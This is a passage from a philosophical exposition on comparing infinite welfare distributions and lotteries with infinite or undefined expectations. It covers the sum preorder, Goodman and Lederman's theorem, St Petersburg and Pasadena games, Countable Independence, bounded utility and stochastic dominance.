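2. Now toss a fair coin, with 2 for A on heads and 2 for B on tails. Whatever happens, the result is at least as good as 1 for C, so by dominance the toss is too.
3. Everyone in A and B has an expected welfare of ½ × 2 = 1, and everyone else expects 0. By Ex Ante Indifference, the toss is as good as 1 for everyone in A and B.
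4. A and B together form one infinite group that does not overlap C. By Askell's result, 1 for that group is incomparable with 1 for C, which contradicts steps 2 and 3.

So giving 2 to everyone in A and giving 1 to everyone in C are incomparable. The same is true of larger numbers. If everyone in A gets 1,000, we replace the coin with a lottery over 1,000 separate infinite groups, so that everyone in these groups again has an expected value of 1.

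The third step doesn't need the full strength of Ex Ante Indifference, only that the toss is *no better* than 1 for everyone in A and B. Ex post prioritarians would presumably agree, since they prefer a sure 1 to an even chance of 2 or 0. Ex post egalitarians have a further reason to agree, because the toss always leaves one group with 2 and the other with nothing. These critics of Ex Ante Indifference therefore cannot easily avoid this argument. They disagree with utilitarians about distributions that differ for only finitely many people, where the shuffling argument relies on risk neutrality and Anteriority.

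### Quasi-Independence

We can make the same argument without a lottery by using the axiom of Quasi-Independence. According to this axiom, for any distributions w, v and u, if w is at least as good as v, then the average of w and u is at least as good as the average of v and u. We take the averages person by person, and u can have any weight less than 1 as long as it is the same in both.

Quasi-Independence follows from Weak Independence and Ex Ante Indifference. Suppose w is at least as good as v, and let p be the weight of w and v in the averages.

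1. Let F be the lottery that yields w with probability p and u otherwise, and let G be the lottery that yields v with probability p and u otherwise. By Weak Independence, F is at least as good as G.
2. Under F, each person x has an expected welfare of p × w(x) + (1 − p) × u(x). This is x's welfare in the average of w and u, so by Ex Ante Indifference F is as good as that average. For the same reason, G is as good as the average of v and u.
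3. The average of w and u is therefore at least as good as the average of v and u.

Suppose again that 2 for A is at least as good as 1 for C. If we average both with 2 for B, then 1 for everyone in A and B is at least as good as a distribution with 1 for B and ½ for C. By Permutation Invariance, 2 for B is at least as good as 1 for C. If we average both of these with 1 for C, then the distribution with 1 for B and ½ for C is at least as good as 1 for C. So 1 for everyone in A and B is at least as good as 1 for C, which contradicts Askell's result.

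Quasi-Independence does not concern risk, but egalitarians still have to reject it, because it implies that (½, ½) is no better than (1, 0) when Ann and Bob are alike.

### Ranking by the sum of the differences

Some infinite distributions do seem comparable. Suppose that in one distribution everyone in A has 2 and Bob, who is not in A, has 0, while in another everyone in A has 0 and Bob has 1. Pareto does not apply, because Bob is better off in the second, but the first is surely better.

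The *sum preorder* gives this result. (A preorder is a ranking that may leave some pairs incomparable.) To compare w with v, we subtract each person's welfare in v from their welfare in w and add up the differences. Then w is at least as good as v exactly when the sum is zero, positive or plus infinity and does not depend on the order in which we add the differences.

| w | v | Differences | Verdict |
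| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann has 3 | Bob and Carol have 1 each | +3, −1, −1 | w is better, by 1 |
| Everyone in A has 2 | Bob has 1 | +2 infinitely often, −1 once | w is better |
| Ann has ¾ | Other people have ½, ¼, ⅛, … | +¾, −½, −¼, −⅛, … | v is better, by ¼ |
| Everyone in A has 1 | Everyone in B has 1 | +1 and −1, both infinitely often | incomparable |

(Everyone not mentioned has 0.)

The condition about order matters in the last row. If we alternate gains and losses, the running total goes back and forth between 1 and 0. It rises forever if we count two gains for every loss, and falls forever if we count two losses for every gain. Since the population has no order of its own, none of these answers is better than the others.

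The rule is simpler if each distribution has only finitely many welfare levels. Then w is at least as good as v exactly when only finitely many people are worse off in w and their total loss is no greater than everyone else's total gain.

The economist Luc Lauwers and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne defended the sum preorder in 2004. Askell accepts its positive verdicts under the name "Weak Catching-Up" but does not claim that they cover every case in which two distributions are comparable.

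Lauwers and Vallentyne also tried to derive the ranking from a principle about transfers. According to this principle, if one distribution is better than another, it remains better after we transfer welfare, possibly infinitely many times, from people above zero to people below zero, without pushing anyone past zero.

Goodman and Lederman show that this principle conflicts with the sum preorder itself. Suppose everyone in A has 2 and everyone else has −2. This is better than everyone in A having 1 and everyone else having −2. Transfers can bring everyone in the better distribution to 0, so by the principle, 0 for everyone is also better than the other distribution. But the sum preorder does not compare these two, since everyone in A is better off with 1 and everyone else is better off with 0. Goodman and Lederman repair the principle by requiring each transfer to bring people closer to their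 levels in the distribution used for comparison, but they note that the repaired principle more or less restates the sum preorder, so it gives the preorder little independent support.

### The largest ranking

Goodman and Lederman's own theorem supports the sum preorder in a different way. We can treat a ranking as the set of ordered pairs (w, v) where w is at least as good as v. The *largest* ranking that satisfies certain axioms is the one that satisfies them and contains every other ranking that does.

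They have given two versions of the theorem:

| Version | Distributions | Axioms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Welfare levels are whole numbers, positive or negative, within some bounds | Pareto, Permutation Invariance, Ex Ante Indifference, Dominance, Additive Invariance |
| November 2024 | Each distribution has finitely many welfare levels | Pareto, Permutation Invariance, Quasi-Independence |

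In both versions, the sum preorder is the largest ranking that satisfies the axioms. The November version covers more distributions, because bounded whole numbers take only finitely many values. Its axioms do not mention lotteries, although the argument for Quasi-Independence relies on them. The August version's restriction to lotteries with finitely many outcomes matters because, if the sum preorder's comparisons are right, Ex Ante Indifference and Dominance conflict when lotteries have infinitely many outcomes.

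The main step is to show that two distributions are incomparable if infinitely many people are better off in each than in the other. Quasi-Independence lets us work with changes in welfare instead of pairs of distributions. If w is at least as good as v, we average both with a distribution in which everyone has the negative of their level in v. It follows that half the change from v to w is at least as good as no change.

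Suppose, then, that infinitely many people lose at least 1, infinitely many others do not lose, and nobody gains more than 2. If this change is at least as good as no change, then by Pareto it would still be at least as good if all the losses were exactly 1 and everyone else gained 2. Now divide the population into four infinite groups, A, B, C and D, and rearrange the change in three ways:

| Change | A | B | C | D |
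| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains go to A | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gains go to B | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Gains go to C | −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

By Permutation Invariance, each of the three changes is at least as good as no change. By Quasi-Independence, so is their average. But the average makes everyone in D worse off and nobody better off, which contradicts Pareto. If some people gain a million for every 1 that others lose, the same argument works but needs a million and one groups and a remainder.

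This leaves cases in which only finitely many people lose. The shuffling argument shows that if there is a ranking in these cases, the sum of the differences determines it.

Goodman and Lederman emphasise that their result is about the largest ranking. Earlier theorems showed that similar rankings were the *smallest*, meaning that any ranking that satisfies the axioms must make at least those comparisons. This left open whether another ranking could satisfy the same axioms and make more comparisons. The new theorem rules that out, so anyone who accepts the axioms must accept that whatever the sum preorder leaves incomparable is incomparable.

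However, the theorem sets only an upper limit. A ranking that compares distributions only when the Pareto principle ranks them also satisfies the November axioms. The theorem therefore does not show that the sum preorder's verdicts are correct, such as its verdict that (9, 0, 0) is better than (2, 2, 2) when infinitely many other people are unaffected.

This limit is also low. Goodman and Lederman ask what share of all pairs of distributions the sum preorder can compare. One natural way to measure this is to toss a fair coin for each person in each distribution to decide whether they get 1 or 0. With probability one, infinitely many people then do better in the first distribution and infinitely many do better in the second, so the sum preorder can't compare the two. By this measure it compares almost no pairs, whereas the rankings in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* compare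 almost all of them.

With infinitely many people, the conflict with Negative Dominance also returns. Suppose that on heads everyone in A gains 2 and everyone in B loses 1, and on tails the reverse. Each person's expected gain is ½, so by Ex Ante Indifference and Pareto the toss is better than no change. But neither outcome is better than no change, since infinitely many people lose either way. This is the Hard Game with groups of people instead of fruit. Someone who accepts Ex Ante Indifference, Pareto and Permutation Invariance has to reject Negative Dominance here, even if they think any two finite distributions are comparable.

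### What fails without the extra axiom

Pareto and Permutation Invariance alone do not make the sum preorder the largest ranking, unless the only welfare levels are 0 and 1. Suppose we keep all the sum preorder's comparisons and add the rule that w is better than v if infinitely many people have at least 2 in w and only finitely many do in v. The extended ranking is consistent and satisfies both conditions, and it ranks 2 for A above 1 for C. Quasi-Independence excludes this ranking, by the argument about A, B and C.

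A similar rule settles Askell's open case by favouring the distribution in which infinitely many people have at least 4. But we could instead favour the one in which only finitely many people have 1 or less. Pareto and Permutation Invariance allow either rule, so they don't determine whether 4s and 1s are better than 3s and 2s. With Quasi-Independence, two such distributions of the same population are incomparable, because changing from 4s and 1s to 3s and 2s would make everyone who has 4 worse off and everyone who has 1 better off.

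In the August version, Goodman and Lederman use a more appealing rule to show that the lottery axioms are needed. On this rule, w is also at least as good as v if everyone who gains from the change to w gains at least as much as anyone loses. The trouble is that this ranking is not transitive:

| Distribution | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 0 |

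X is at least as good as Y, because A gains 2 and B loses 1. Y is at least as good as Z, because C gains 2 while A and B lose 1 each. But X is not at least as good as Z, because A gains only 1 and B loses 2. This failure of transitivity does not affect the conclusion that the sum preorder needs an extra axiom, because the rule about infinitely many people with at least 2 also establishes it.

### Infinitely many welfare levels

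The theorem also fails if a distribution may contain infinitely many different welfare levels. Goodman and Lederman compare a distribution in which everyone in A has 1 with one in which the members of B have 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum preorder does not rank them, because the fractions and the gains to A both add up to infinity.

Yet 1 for A seems better, since infinitely many people gain a whole unit and, for any positive amount, only finitely many lose more than that. We can add a rule to the sum preorder that ranks such pairs this way without violating any of the axioms. The argument with four groups does not apply, because the number of groups required depends on how large the gains are compared with the smallest loss, and here there is no smallest loss.

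Goodman and Lederman show that the sum preorder still compares as many pairs as possible when nobody's gain or loss is smaller than some fixed amount. They leave open whether there is a largest ranking for all distributions with real-numbered welfare levels. Pivato (2026) announced a talk by Lederman in the *Online Social Choice and Welfare Seminar*, in which the theorem was still limited to finitely many levels. The talk's abstract calls the sum preorder the "common core" of the prominent utilitarian rankings and the extra axiom "Pointwise Independence".

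The answer to the open question seems to be no. Consider two distributions, S and T, in which welfare levels shrink as the number of people who have them grows:

| Welfare level | People in A who have it in S | People in B who have it in T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 1/2 | – | 4 |
| 1/6 | 36 | – |
| 1/24 | – | 576 |
| 1/120 | 14,400 | – |
| 1/720 | – | 518,400 |

The table continues in the same way, with (*k*!)² people at level 1/*k*! in row *k*. Everyone else has 0. If we count people with at least 1/120, S is ahead by 14,437 to 580. If we count people with at least 1/720, T is ahead by 518,980 to 14,437. As the threshold falls, the lead keeps alternating between S and T, and the ratio of the larger count to the smaller grows without limit.

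To refute the claim that S is at least as good as T with everyone's welfare doubled, we would have to average finitely many rearrangements so that B's losses at least offset A's gains at every level. This is impossible because S's lead at its best levels eventually exceeds any fixed ratio. Some ranking that satisfies all the axioms therefore makes S at least as good as T doubled. For the same reason, another such ranking makes T at least as good as S doubled. A largest ranking would have to include both comparisons. Since T doubled is better than T and S doubled is better than S, S would then be better than itself.

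## Two people with unlimited welfare: infinite expected values

A case with only two people can be as problematic as one with infinitely many if there is no limit to how well off people can be and a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes.

The standard example is the *St Petersburg game*. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Ann's welfare is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The chances are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so each possible result adds 1 to her expected welfare, which is therefore infinite. Yet her actual welfare is always finite, and there is a ¾ chance that it is at most 4.

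The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed it in 1713 about a game with money prizes. Gabriel Cramér and Nicolaus's cousin Daniel both replied that extra money is worth less and less to a person. Cramér took the square root of each prize and concluded that a game paying 1, 2, 4 and so on is worth about 2.9 coins. The economist Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. This reply doesn't help in Ann's case, because the numbers already measure welfare.

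Adding 1 to every result, so that Ann gets 3, 5, 9 and so on, gives what the philosopher Mark Colyvan calls the *Petrograd game*. Its expected welfare is also infinite, so if all infinite expectations count as the same, Ex Ante Indifference implies that the two games are equally good. But the Petrograd game strictly dominates the other. Its chance of yielding at least 3 is 1 rather than ½, its chance of yielding at least 5 is ½ rather than ¼, and so on. When one finite lottery strictly dominates another, it always has a larger area under its graph and so a higher expected value. The Petrograd graph also encloses an extra area of exactly 1, but the total area under each graph is infinite.

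A defender of Ex Ante Indifference can answer that an infinite expectation is not a value that two lotteries can share, so the principle does not apply. This answer does not work for Anteriority, which is not stated in terms of expected values.

### A total that is always 2 higher

Goodsell's *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (2020) gives an example with two people, inspired by one from Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2009). Again someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. In lottery I, Ann and Bob both get the St Petersburg result. In lottery II, one more toss picks Ann or Bob to get double the St Petersburg result, and the other gets 2.

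| First heads | Chance | Lottery I (Ann, Bob) | Total | Lottery II (Ann, Bob), even chances | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toss 1 | ½ | (2, 2) | 4 | (4, 2) or (2, 4) | 6 |
| Toss 2 | ¼ | (4, 4) | 8 | (8, 2) or (2, 8) | 10 |
| Toss 3 | ⅛ | (8, 8) | 16 | (16, 2) or (2, 16) | 18 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | (16, 16) | 32 | (32, 2) or (2, 32) | 34 |

The table continues in the same way. Under lottery II, Ann gets 4 only if the first toss lands heads and the extra toss favours her, which has a chance of ½ × ½ = ¼. She gets 8 with chance ¼ × ½ = ⅛, 16 with chance ⅛ × ½ = 1/16, and so on. She gets 2 whenever the extra toss goes against her, which has a chance of ½. Her chances are the same under lottery I. The same is true of Bob, so by Anteriority the two lotteries are equally good.

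But the total is 2 higher under lottery II however the coin lands. By statewise dominance, anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare must therefore count lottery II as better. This argument does not rely on independence or risk neutrality.

The extra 2 arises because welfare has no limit. Suppose instead that nobody's welfare can exceed 8, so that each person has a ½ chance of 2, a ¼ chance of 4 and a ¼ chance of 8. If both always get the same result, the total is 4 with chance ½, 8 with chance ¼ and 16 with chance ¼. If one of them always gets 2 while the other gets 4 or 8, the total is 6 or 10, with even chances. Either way, the expected total is 8. The second arrangement usually gives the higher total, but the first makes up for this with its ¼ chance of 16. If we raise the limit to 16, the first makes up for it with a ⅛ chance of 32. Each time we double the limit, this compensating total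 doubles and its probability halves. With no limit, there is no such total to offset the second arrangement's advantage, so the extra 2 remains.

Prioritarians have the same problem. Suppose the welfare levels are 4, 16, 64 and so on, whose square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on. If an ex post prioritarian adds up the roots, lottery II scores 2 more than lottery I in every state. The problem arises for anyone who adds up a function of welfare that grows without limit. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber derived a sum of this kind from statewise dominance for society and stochastic dominance for individuals. If infinite lotteries are allowed, those two conditions are compatible only if the function has a limit.

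Ex post egalitarians avoid this problem because they already reject Anteriority. They would probably prefer lottery I, which keeps Ann and Bob equal and never gives either less than 2, while under lottery II one of them always has only 2.

Goodsell concludes that Anteriority cannot hold in general, because dominance is more fundamental. That is plausible if totals are the right way to rank outcomes for two people. But it leaves a puzzle about the simple argument for Anteriority, that a lottery can't be better if it isn't better for anyone. On this view, Lottery II is better even though neither Ann nor Bob has better chances in it.

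### The same problem for one person

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's own theorem concerns a single person's gambles. It shows that the following three assumptions are inconsistent if the gambles include St Petersburg games and others like them:

- A gamble is better than another if it pays more in every state, by at least some fixed amount.
- If two gambles are equally good, then their difference (what one pays minus what the other pays, state by state) is exactly as good as getting 0 for certain.
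- Two gambles that offer the same chances of the same amounts are equally good.

Ann and Bob's numbers are enough to prove it. Let S be the St Petersburg result, and let A and B be what Ann and Bob get in lottery II. All three give the same chances of the same amounts, so A is as good as S, and S is as good as B. By the second assumption, A − S and S − B are each as good as 0, and so as good as each other. By the same assumption, the difference between them is also as good as 0. But that difference is A + B − 2S, which is 2 in every state (for example, 4 + 2 − 4, or 8 + 2 − 8), and by the first assumption a certain 2 is better than 0, which is a contradiction.

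The second assumption is demanding. Someone who ranks results by their square roots is indifferent between a certain 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100. Subtracting the first from the second leaves an even chance of gaining 75 or losing 25, and their attitude to risk gives them no reason to value that gamble at exactly 0. But the assumption is natural for someone who is risk-neutral, and Ex Ante Indifference is a principle of risk neutrality.

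Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane conclude that if value is unlimited and the first two assumptions hold, the value of a gamble doesn't depend only on its chances. Lottery II could then be better for both Ann and Bob, presumably by 1 each, even though it gives them the same chances as lottery I. That removes the puzzle about for whose sake lottery II is better, but it is very hard to see what Ann would gain.

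### The Pasadena game

In the St Petersburg game the expected value is at least infinite in a definite direction. Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations* (2004) introduced a game that has no expected value at all. The coin works as before, but the results alternate between gains and losses: 2, −2, 8/3, −4, 32/5 and so on. In general, the result is 2ⁿ/n if the first heads is on toss n and n is odd, and −2ⁿ/n if n is even. This is the *Pasadena game*. Multiplying each result by its chance gives

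1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ⅕ − …

If we add these in order, they approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But suppose we take one gain and then two losses each time:

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + …

Combining each gain with the loss that follows it turns this into ½ − ¼ + ⅙ − ⅛ + …, which adds up to about 0.35, exactly half the original sum, even though every term still appears once. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity.

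Nover and Hájek argue against treating the order of the tosses as the right one. They imagine that someone writes each result on a card, drops the cards and stacks them in a different order. The game hasn't changed, because the cards still describe the same results with the same chances.

Ex Ante Indifference therefore doesn't apply when Ann faces a Pasadena game, which has no expected value. Unlike Anteriority, it doesn't even imply that the game is as good as an identical game played with another coin.

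The usual axioms don't help either. The statistician Terrence Fine proved that they are compatible with any finite values for the Pasadena game, the St Petersburg game and the *Altadena game*, which pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every case. Someone could therefore satisfy the axioms and still prefer the Pasadena game to the Altadena game. This is because ordinary independence covers only finite mixtures, and no finite mixture of sure outcomes is a Pasadena game. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover take Fine's result as a reason to look for new axioms.

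### Leaving these lotteries out

The most modest response is to restrict Ex Ante Indifference to lotteries in which everyone's expected welfare is finite. For any finite number of people, ranking such lotteries by expected total welfare satisfies the restricted principle, independence and both kinds of dominance. Independence holds even for mixtures of infinitely many lotteries, as long as the mixture also has a finite expectation. But a mixture of lotteries with finite expectations can have an infinite one. For example, mixing the certainties of getting 2, 4, 8 and so on, with chances ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on respectively, produces the St Petersburg game.

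One problem with the restricted principle is that it also excludes any lottery with a small chance of leading to an excluded one. If Ann has a one-in-a-billion chance of playing a St Petersburg game, and otherwise gets 50, her expected welfare is infinite. So the principle applies only if we are certain that no such game is involved. Even a tiny chance that an offer of the game is genuine is enough to rule out that certainty, which answers the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's objection that anyone who offers the game is lying because nobody has an unlimited bank.

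Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) argues that the problem affects real decisions. In its model, our descendants spread into isolated clusters, each of which may die out or found another. If founding is at least as likely as dying out, the clusters' expected combined lifespan is infinite. Since those years could be good or bad on average, the expected value of the future is undefined, like that of the Pasadena game. Even a small probability that this model is right makes the expected total value undefined for every option we have. Expected value would then fail to rank saving a child above doing nothing, even if saving the child adds the same amount of value to every possible future.

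The model is speculative, as Wilkinson acknowledges, but it only needs some chance of being right, which is hard to deny.

The restriction also needs a justification. Goodsell warns, about a similar restriction to finite populations, that an argument for the restricted version of Anteriority must be flawed if it also supports the unrestricted version. The simple argument is of this kind, because Ann's and Bob's chances are as equal in lotteries I and II as in any pair of finite lotteries.

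### Relative and weak expectations

Colyvan proposed in 2008 that we compare two options by taking the difference between them in each state and then the expected value of those differences. The Petrograd game always pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game, so it is better by 1. Lottery II always has 2 more in total than lottery I, so it is better by 2. The rule also satisfies a natural form of independence. If we toss a second coin and replace both options with the same third lottery on tails, the difference on tails is 0, so the expected difference halves and keeps its sign.

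The method depends on which results occur together. If different coins settle the two games, the difference between them has no expected value, because whatever one game yields, the other has an infinite expectation. So the method doesn't rank a Petrograd game above a St Petersburg game played with another coin, even though the Petrograd game stochastically dominates it. It also doesn't compare Ann's prospect in lottery I with her identical prospect in lottery II. Half the time she gains S from the switch and half the time she loses S − 2, so her expected gain and expected loss are both infinite.

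Martin Peterson found another gap. One game pays 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, plus a ticket for a separate St Petersburg game if the first heads is on the second toss. A second game has the same payoffs but gives the ticket only if the first heads is on the third toss. The first game is clearly better, because its chance of yielding the ticket is ¼ instead of ⅛. But the expected difference between the games is plus infinity if the first heads is on the second toss and minus infinity if it is on the third.

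Kenny Easwaran's proposal of the same year values a game by its average result over many plays. If someone plays the Pasadena game enough times, that average is almost certain to be close to 0.69, which he calls the game's *weak expectation*. The Altadena game's weak expectation is 1 higher. An even chance of playing either game has a weak expectation halfway between theirs, so ordinary independence holds among games that have weak expectations.

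The St Petersburg game has no finite weak expectation, because the average result keeps growing as the number of plays grows. Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, points out that some games with both gains and losses, similar to the Pasadena game, also lack one. An example is the *Agnesi game*, which Wilkinson discusses. Its results follow a symmetrical curve centred on 0, with tails so thick that the average of a million plays is no more predictable than a single play. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, argues from a modified Pasadena game that a weak expectation can be a very poor guide to the value of playing once. This objection is serious for Ann because she has only one life to which the result applies.

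### Infinite numbers

The trouble may be that ordinary arithmetic has only one positive infinity. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) uses the surreal numbers, which include infinitely many infinite numbers and follow the usual rules of arithmetic. In the usual theory, an even chance of an infinitely good prize or nothing has the same infinite expected value as an even chance of that prize or 10,000. If the prize is worth the infinite number ω, the two gambles are worth ½ω and ½ω + 5,000, so the second is better. Chen and Rubio prove that such rankings can satisfy independence and respect dominance, but they consider only finitely many possible states.

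The St Petersburg game has infinitely many. Let v be its value. If the first toss lands heads, Ann gets 2, and if it lands tails, she faces the same game with every prize doubled. So by ordinary independence,

v = ½ × 2 + ½ × (value of the doubled game).

If the doubled game is worth 2v, then v = 1 + v, which no surreal number satisfies. The doubled game must instead be worth 2v − 2.

That is also the value of the total in lottery I, which is a doubled St Petersburg game. The total in lottery II is 2 higher, so it is worth 2v. With infinite numbers, lottery II therefore ranks above lottery I, as dominance requires. But each person's prospect is worth v in both lotteries, so the value of a lottery for society is no longer the sum of its values for Ann and Bob.

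Russell and Isaacs (2020) raise another difficulty in *Infinite Prospects*. A version of the St Petersburg game that pays nothing if it lasts more than *n* tosses has an expected value of *n*, and the full game dominates it. So for someone who is risk-neutral about finite lotteries, the full game is better than any finite amount. But the full game always pays a finite amount, so anything better than every finite amount is better than the game. No outcome could therefore be exactly as good as the game, whatever numbers we use to represent value.

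### Independence over infinite mixtures

Russell and Isaacs extend independence from mixtures with finitely many parts to mixtures with infinitely many. Under *Countable Independence*, if every part of one mixture is at least as good as the corresponding part of another, then the first mixture is at least as good, and it is better if any part with a positive chance is better than its counterpart.

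The St Petersburg game violates this condition if it is better than each of its possible results. We can regard the game as a mixture of those results, with chances ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, or as a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself, with the same chances. Each copy is better than the corresponding result, so the condition would imply that the game is better than itself.

Weak expectations also conflict with the condition. Suppose we group the Pasadena game's results in pairs and replace each pair by its average. The pairs contribute ½, 1/12, 1/30 and so on to the expected value, which is 0.69. If we instead group each gain with two losses, the groups contribute ¼, 1/24, 1/60 and so on, and the expected value is 0.35. All these contributions are positive, so their order doesn't affect either sum. By Countable Independence, the Pasadena game would be exactly as good as both of the resulting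 lotteries, although one has twice the expected value of the other.

Russell and Isaacs illustrate why someone might care about the condition. Lin values every extra dollar equally and has a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays dollars. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a second such game, played with another coin, and to add $100. The trip to meet the stranger costs only $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that the second coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so the stranger's ticket pays $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home. Any other result would also have been finite, so whatever she learned, she would have ended up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

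Defenders of ordinary independence often argue that people who violate it make plans they will predictably abandon, or would pay to avoid information. Lin shows that the same argument supports Countable Independence. People who reject ordinary independence, such as Buchak, already know this argument and will not be persuaded. But a utilitarian who follows Harsanyi in treating independence as part of rationality needs a reason to accept it for finitely many parts but not for countably many.

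Russell and Isaacs show that, under Countable Independence, no endless sequence of options can have each option at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed starting point. This doesn't rule out infinite value. With staying at home as the starting point, someone might think that any chance of visiting an aquarium is better than a certain visit to a park. Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that the rankings that satisfy Countable Independence are those we can represent by lists of bounded numbers, where a later number matters only if all the earlier ones tie. These lists cannot represent welfare that doubles without end.

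### A ceiling on welfare

The simplest ranking of this kind is the one in which welfare itself has an upper and a lower limit. Kenneth Arrow recommended bounded utility in 1970 as a way to avoid the St Petersburg paradox. If Ann's and Bob's welfare is bounded, every lottery gives them finite expectations. Ranking by expected total welfare then satisfies Ex Ante Indifference, dominance and independence, even over infinite mixtures. (Limits on each person's welfare don't remove similar conflicts when infinitely many people are involved.)

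Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method builds something like a ceiling into its utility scale. It assumes *continuity*, meaning that if one option ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. Suppose Ann prefers a certain 4 to a certain 2, and a St Petersburg game to both. Any chance of the game, however small, with 2 otherwise, is better than a certain 4. If she has no chance of the game, she gets 2, which is worse than 4. So no mixture is exactly as good as 4, which violates continuity. If the method is to cover infinite lotteries, the utilities it produces must therefore be bounded.

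If welfare has its own scale, a ceiling is a substantive claim. Suppose nobody's welfare can exceed 100. Someone at 99 should then refuse any improvement, however great, that brings a 2% risk of falling to 0, since 0.98 × 100 is 98. Vann McGee objected that a bounded scale makes a thousand years of bliss worth less than a chocolate bar today if the bliss is far enough in the future. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if the extra time is long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they require an unbounded scale. Russell and Isaacs find both these examples and their own argument persuasive, and admit that they are not sure what to think.

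A prioritarian can avoid the ceiling on welfare by adding up a function of each person's welfare that levels off, which limits the moral weight of welfare without limiting welfare itself. This keeps Anteriority, dominance and independence over infinite mixtures, and gives up only risk neutrality. But it requires extreme caution at very high levels of welfare, because no gain to someone very well off could make up for even a moderate loss to someone else.

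### Stochastic dominance alone

All these proposals try to assign values to lotteries or compare them in pairs. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) suggests that we might drop expectations and keep only stochastic dominance, so that we may choose any option that no other option dominates. If we apply this rule to total welfare, we must choose the Petrograd game over the St Petersburg game, the Altadena game over the Pasadena game, and lottery II over lottery I, and Anteriority fails as before.

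Dominance itself satisfies independence, even over infinite mixtures. A mixture's chance of yielding at least a given amount is the weighted average of its parts' chances, so if each part dominates its counterpart, the mixture does too. The St Petersburg game causes no contradiction, because it doesn't dominate a certain payoff of 4 or more.

However, dominance leaves many lotteries unranked. If only the number of lives saved matters, a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people does not dominate a 51% chance of saving 10, because the second option is slightly more likely to save someone. Choosing the second would still be absurd.

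Tarsney answers that anyone who cares about the total value in the world is very uncertain about how much there already is, as well as about the effects of their own choice. Suppose we can take an even chance of adding 3 to the total or subtracting 1. For any level *t*, the gamble could raise the total to *t* if the rest of the world is up to 3 short of it, and could drop the total below *t* if the rest of the world is at *t* or less than 1 above it. If our uncertainty is spread widely enough, the first case is always more likely than the second. Taking the gamble then gives us a better chance of reaching every level, so it dominates refusing.

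This effect is much weaker for long shots. With a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous gain and otherwise a loss of 1, taking the gamble can dominate only if the value of the rest of the world has at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of lying within any range of length 1. So we may often refuse such gambles, even if their expected value is vast. Ann can also never be required to prefer the St Petersburg game to every certain level of welfare it might yield. If the game plus the background dominated each of its possible results plus the background, it would dominate the mixture of them, and so would dominate itself, which is impossible.

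It is odd that uncertainty about distant parts of the world should determine whether we have to take a gamble here, though Tarsney accepts and defends this implication. A similar objection applies to Fleurbaey's rule, under which the welfare of the dead affects how we evaluate risks to the living.

Little of Ex Ante Indifference survives on Tarsney's view. Neither a certain 50 nor a coin toss between 0 and 100 dominates the other, whatever our background uncertainty, because adding the same independent uncertainty to both leaves the difference between the areas under their graphs at zero. We may therefore choose either. But if we raise the 50 to 51, Ex Ante Indifference and Pareto imply that it is now better than the toss, while on Tarsney's view whether it is better depends on how uncertain we are about everything else.

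## A lottery that favours every person and always ends worse

The St Petersburg cases depended on unlimited welfare. With infinitely many people, Ex Ante Indifference can conflict with dominance even if everyone's welfare always stays in the range from 0 to 1, so that everyone's expected welfare is finite.

The conflict appears once we try to rank lotteries over infinite distributions. The sum preorder, which compares distributions by adding up the differences person by person, ranks some of them but gives none a value that we could multiply by a probability. Suppose we know only that one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third. As Meacham points out in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, we still don't know whether to choose the second for certain or an even chance of the first or third. That depends on how much better each is than the next.

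### Expectations person by person

Meacham, Nick Bostrom and Frank Arntzenius suggest working out each person's expected welfare, then comparing the results. Wilkinson (2020) calls this idea *Local Expectations* in *Infinite aggregation and risk*. Under it, one lottery is at least as good as another if its expected distribution is at least as good as the other's.

Like Lederman's Expectationalism about goods, Local Expectations is equivalent to Ex Ante Indifference as long as every expected distribution is a possible outcome.

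Local Expectations works well in simple cases. Suppose a fair coin gives everyone 2 on heads and 0 on tails, while the alternative gives 1 to every second person and 0 to the rest for certain. By Pareto, the alternative is worse than heads and better than tails, but this doesn't settle whether to toss the coin. The differences in total welfare are all infinite, so we can't weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. But the toss gives everyone an expected welfare of 1. By Pareto, 1 for everyone is better than 1 for every second person, so Local Expectations favours the toss.

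The verdict in Meacham's own example is also sensible. Infinitely many babies have candy, and each has a welfare of 2. We could gamble all the candy, with a ⅓ chance that every baby ends up with a welfare of 3 and a ⅔ chance that every baby ends up with a welfare of 1. Each baby's expected welfare would fall to 5/3, so we should leave the candy alone.

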